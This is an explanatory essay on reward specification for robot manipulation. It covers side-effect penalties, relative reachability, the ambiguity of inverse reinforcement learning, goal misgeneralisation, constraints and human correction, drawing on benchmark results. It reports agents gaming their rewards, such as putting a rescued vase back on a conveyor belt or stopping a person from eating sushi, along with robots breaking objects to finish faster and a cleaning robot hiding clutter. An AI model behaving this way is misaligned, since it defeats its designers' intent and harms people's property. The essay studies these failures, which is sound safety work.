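Suppose a judge inspects the scene after each attempt and is always right about whether the robot has put a mug on its coaster. This would remove the false positives of the previous section, but the specification problem, the gap between what people want and what the training signal rewards, would remain. The reward would ignore how the mug got there, so the robot could knock over a glass on the way and still earn it. The reward would also leave open what the robot does in scenes unlike those it trained in, so the robot could fail as soon as someone moves the coaster.

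Damage penalties and more careful demonstrations made robots much safer in experiments where the designers knew which harms to measure. Varied training scenes help robots handle unfamiliar situations. All of these measures depend on people anticipating what matters, so much of the judgement that once went into a reward formula now goes into choosing penalties, demonstrations and training scenes.

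### Harm on the way to the coaster

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that moves a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for delivering the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A reward that depends on only one part of the environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot can do a lot of damage for a tiny gain. For a robot placing a mug on a coaster with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing ten steps sooner raises the discounted reward by about a tenth, and breaking a glass on the way subtracts nothing. The final image may not show the damage, for example if the glass fell off the table or the mug landed hard enough to chip its base.

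*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for navigation robots, calls a success that includes a collision a "dirty success" and measures the share of successes that are dirty. The same ratio is useful for robot arms. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested simulated arms with extra objects placed along their usual path. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) simulated damage from impacts, heat and liquids, and ran two tasks on a physical arm. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

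| Policy and task | Completed | Completed without harm | Dirty share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, 80 household tasks in clutter (simulated) | 61% | 48% | 21% |
| GR00T, an Nvidia VLA, opening a microwave door (simulated) | 92% | 4% | 96% |
| Imitation policy, shelving a box and pouring water (physical) | 70% | 5% | 93% |
| Same tasks, demonstrations with damage removed (physical) | 75% | 65% | 13% |

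The rows use different definitions of harm, so they can't be used to rank the policies. GR00T also wasn't trained on the specific task, and each physical row covers only 20 trials. But the last two rows have nearly equal completion rates and differ by 12 safe completions, which is too many to be luck. Measuring only completion would have shown almost no difference between a policy that usually toppled or spilled something and one that rarely did.

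All four policies learned by imitation. Balaji and colleagues also used reinforcement learning alone to train a simulated robot to place a plate. With only the task reward, it completed almost no episodes safely. When they subtracted a penalty proportional to the damage, it completed over 80% safely.

A correct signal does not always make side effects more common. In the drawer experiments of *CriticHack*, the arm sometimes also opened the upper drawer. Training on true completion raised the share of episodes in which this happened by 5.0 percentage points from one starting policy and by 0.3 from the other. The 95% interval for the larger increase runs from about 0.6 to 9.6 points. The reward did not depend on the upper drawer, so the effect of training on this behavior probably depended on what the starting policy already tended to do.

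### Penalising the loss of options

A designer who thinks of the glass can subtract reward for breaking it, but a kitchen contains more breakable things than anyone will list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a general penalty for actions that make states harder or impossible to reach. At each step, the agent receives

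r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where s′ is the new state, b is a baseline state for comparison, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The measure d is

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the mug is either on or off the coaster, and each of two glasses is either whole or broken. That makes eight states. With both glasses whole, the robot can reach all eight. After breaking one glass it can reach only four, so d is 4/8, and after breaking both it can reach only two, so d is 6/8. Moving the mug adds no penalty because the robot can move it back. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for one broken glass, so breaking the second adds no further penalty.

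Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent gained 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each move. Without the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the shortest path and pushed a box into a corner, where it could never be retrieved. With it, the agent took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

The hardest choice is the baseline. If it is the starting scene, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything permanently. In another gridworld, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

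Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by asking what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. Even then, someone has to define "doing nothing". For an arm holding a mug, it might mean switching off the motors. Doing nothing would then also drop the mug, so the robot would receive no penalty for dropping it.

The exact calculation is also impractical outside gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states. Ten objects that can each be in 100 positions have 10²⁰ possible arrangements, and a robot with a camera has to infer the arrangement from images. The formula also weights all states equally, so an heirloom glass counts no more than a cheap one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would again require people to express what they care about.

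### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A person could instead show the robot how to avoid the glass. Suppose they always take a detour that adds four seconds. Hitting the glass must then be worse to them than losing four seconds, but a penalty equal to five seconds of delay explains the detour as well as one equal to 5,000.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this ambiguity in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

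Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability of reaching s′, V is the value under π, and both sums run over all next states. The reward in the current state cancels because it is the same whatever the robot does. Since values are sums of discounted rewards, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each leaves all the inequalities true. The all-zero reward described earlier also satisfies them.

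More than one reward can fit the same policy, even when the whole policy is known, so more demonstrations of that policy don't remove the ambiguity. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the rewards that fit, one that also maximises certain other properties. This gives the program a definite answer, but the demonstrations don't show that it is the right one.

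Inconsistent behaviour can reveal more. Suppose people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α measures how random they are. If they take the detour nine times for every time they push straight through, the detour must be worth α log 9, or about 2.2α, more to them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse what remains unknown under this kind of randomness. The rewards that fit all have the form

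r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

for some function V, and any V will do. The last two terms are a form of potential-based shaping, so they don't change the best behaviour in the original setting. But E[V(s′)] depends on what each action does there. Two of these rewards can therefore recommend different behaviour on a wet table, where the same push moves the mug further.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

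Training a policy with the perfect judge leaves a similar ambiguity. If the coaster never moves during training, "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug 30 centimetres to the right of the robot" earn the same rewards in every episode. A robot that has learned the second rule will put the mug on the bare table once someone moves the coaster. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Rohin Shah and their colleagues described this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though every reward in training was correct. Langosco's group trained a game-playing agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and the agent kept running there after the researchers moved the coin.

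This differs from reward exploitation because the judge would give no reward for the mug on the bare table. The error appears only after training, when the robot is no longer learning from the judge.

Some current robot policies fail in a similar way. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that exceed 90% success on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks whose test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes. When the researchers moved an object slightly, the arm reached for where the object had been. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped at the bottle's usual position, and when they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with a meaningless string of letters hardly changed the movement. Success often fell to zero when positions or tasks changed, although π₀.₅ still reached 38% on one group of tasks with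 moved objects.

These policies learned by imitation, without any reward, so the result is only analogous to goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning. It still shows that high success in familiar scenes is weak evidence that a robot has learned to follow the instruction.

How the policies were trained also matters. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 80 tasks, with random object positions and 20 wordings of each instruction. After this training, harder wordings lowered success by six to eight percentage points, while unfamiliar objects and textures made almost no difference. These policies clearly used the instruction, but they could still misunderstand it.

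The stacking experiment in *CriticHack* shows that a correct reward can leave unspecified how a policy should identify its target. Training on true success eliminated stacks of the wrong cube, but within each arrangement the target cube always stood in the same position. A policy that had learned to take the cube from that position would also have earned full reward, so the result doesn't show that the policy had learned to look for the red cube.

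### Where the designer's choices went

Even with a perfect judge, someone has to define success. If all the example photographs show an empty mug with its handle to the right, a full mug with its handle to the left may or may not count as success. Whoever takes the photographs decides this, perhaps without noticing. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a mug as badly placed if it tilts more than 30 degrees from its original orientation.

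Measures of how carefully a robot moves also need thresholds. Rasouli and colleagues count a violation when a robot displaces a supporting object, such as a chopping board, by more than 10 centimetres. Li and colleagues, including Rasouli, set the limit for objects outside the task at one centimetre. A glass pushed five centimetres would be acceptable under the first rule but a collision under the second. Some contact is normal in a crowded kitchen, so neither limit is wrong, but robots trained on the two rules would behave differently.

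A time limit determines whether a slow, careful attempt counts as a failure. A step cost, which subtracts a small amount c for every step, also trades care against speed. Suppose success earns 1 and the robot can take either of two routes to the coaster:

| Route | Steps | Success | Breaks the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 40 | 95% | 10% |
| Around the glass | 80 | 98% | 0% |

If breaking the glass costs D and later rewards are not discounted, the average returns are

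0.95 − 40c − 0.10D and 0.98 − 80c

The careful route is better only if 0.03 + 0.10D exceeds 40c. With c = 0.001, the penalty for a broken glass, D, must be more than a tenth of the reward for a successful delivery. With c = 0.01, it must be more than 3.7 times that reward. If nobody has set a penalty for the glass, the robot takes the careful route only if c is below 0.00075.

The trade-off remains even without a step cost, because the discount factor also favours speed. With γ = 0.99 and no step cost or glass penalty, the straight route is worth about 0.64 and the careful one about 0.44. A designer who chose 0.99 to make training stable has therefore also set how strongly the robot favours speed. RECAP's failure penalty and the step cost in Robometer's recommended recipe involve the same kind of choice.

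The choice of tasks may matter most. A robot that practises only on a table without a glass never has to learn to avoid one, whatever its reward.

### Constraints instead of prices

A penalty puts a price on breaking the glass, and a sufficiently large reward can outweigh it. A constraint rules out the trade. The designer asks for the policy with the highest expected return whose probability of causing harm stays below a limit δ:

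maximise J(π) subject to P(harm) ≤ δ

People can state many constraints in words. The prompt in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests general AI models on robot tasks, includes rules such as lifting an object clear of its neighbours, keeping it upright and lowering it close to the surface before letting go. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses constraints such as avoiding a wine bottle. It also counts pushing another object into the bottle as a violation, which a rule about the gripper alone would miss.

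Constraints work well when people know exactly what the robot must avoid, but they are too rigid as a general rule against side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep its starting state reachable. It could never make an omelette, because it could not break the eggs. A strict rule can also prevent learning, as it did in *CriticHack* when any movement of another drawer cancelled the reward.

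### Treating the reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted. In outline, if r̃ is the stated reward and r is a possible true one, Bayes' rule gives

p(r | r̃) ∝ p(r̃ | r) · p(r)

The designer is assumed to choose a stated reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose the mug robot trained without a laptop on the table. The designer would have written the same reward whether or not wetting a laptop mattered, so the stated reward is no evidence either way. If the robot starts by giving equal probability to penalties of 0 and 10, its expected penalty for a spill remains 5. When a laptop appears, even a small chance of a spill can justify a detour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the resulting policy as risk-averse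 where the stated reward is ambiguous, and reports promising results on toy problems.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method gives the wrong answer if the reward was already flawed during training. If a glass stood on the training table and the designer forgot to mention it in the reward, the robot would infer that the glass doesn't matter. The mug robot's original side-effect problem would remain unsolved, although the method could still help with objects that appear later.

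### Human correction

A person watching the robot can stop it before it reaches the glass, without having listed glasses in advance as things to avoid. *Parenting* (2019) argues that, in one gridworld, an agent guided by human input would not push a box into a corner to finish faster, because the person would never reinforce that choice. Balaji and colleagues used people's judgement before training. Operators who saw live damage readings recorded safer demonstrations, and policies trained on those demonstrations were safer too.

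Whether a correction has a lasting effect depends on the algorithm. If an operator steers the mug around the glass, RECAP trains the policy to copy the detour, because it labels every correction as good. HIL-SERL relies on the reward instead, so if the shorter route earns a higher reward, the policy could learn to go straight again once the operator stops intervening. Preventing this would require changing the reward too.

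Krakovna and colleagues also doubt that an agent will learn to be careful in general from human feedback. They expect this to depend on how varied the supervised situations are and how well the agent generalises from them. For example, a robot that is corrected only when it moves near glasses may still knock over a vase.

### Narrow tasks and growing autonomy

These gaps may be tolerable for a robot arm in a fixed work area. An engineer can remove the glass, fix the coaster in place, cap the arm's force and have someone watch the first hours of practice. A policy that has memorised the coaster's position then works, and the engineer doesn't need a general method for preventing side effects. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in every test trial under roughly these conditions.

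Policies that succeed more often may also be safer, but not always. Li and colleagues conclude that competence and collision avoidance "are not in tension", because π₀.₅ succeeded more often and collided less than another policy, X-VLA. But in clutter, a third policy, π₀, succeeded more often than X-VLA (47% against 40%) and also had collisions in more episodes (45% against 39%). All three policies had learned from demonstrations planned to avoid collisions, whereas a policy that learns only from a success signal has no such examples to copy.

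Amodei and colleagues argue that the risks grow as robots use more reinforcement learning, work in more complex surroundings and act with less supervision. More objects create more chances for side effects, and people have fewer chances to correct a machine that acts directly on the world. Dharna and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets. They regard this as inconvenient in a home but alarming in safety-critical work such as controlling a fusion reactor.

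Evidence from robot arms supports part of this argument. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding six objects to a clean scene roughly tripled π₀.₅'s collision rate, and further objects made little difference. Most of the added risk may therefore appear as soon as a robot moves from a cleared table to an ordinary kitchen. Collisions also occurred in 32% of episodes with multi-step tasks, compared with 19% with single-step tasks. The increase came entirely from failed episodes, which suggests accumulating mistakes more than harmful shortcuts. Greater competence should reduce such mistakes, but it gives a robot no incentive to avoid breaking the glass if breaking it never makes the mug less likely to reach the coaster.
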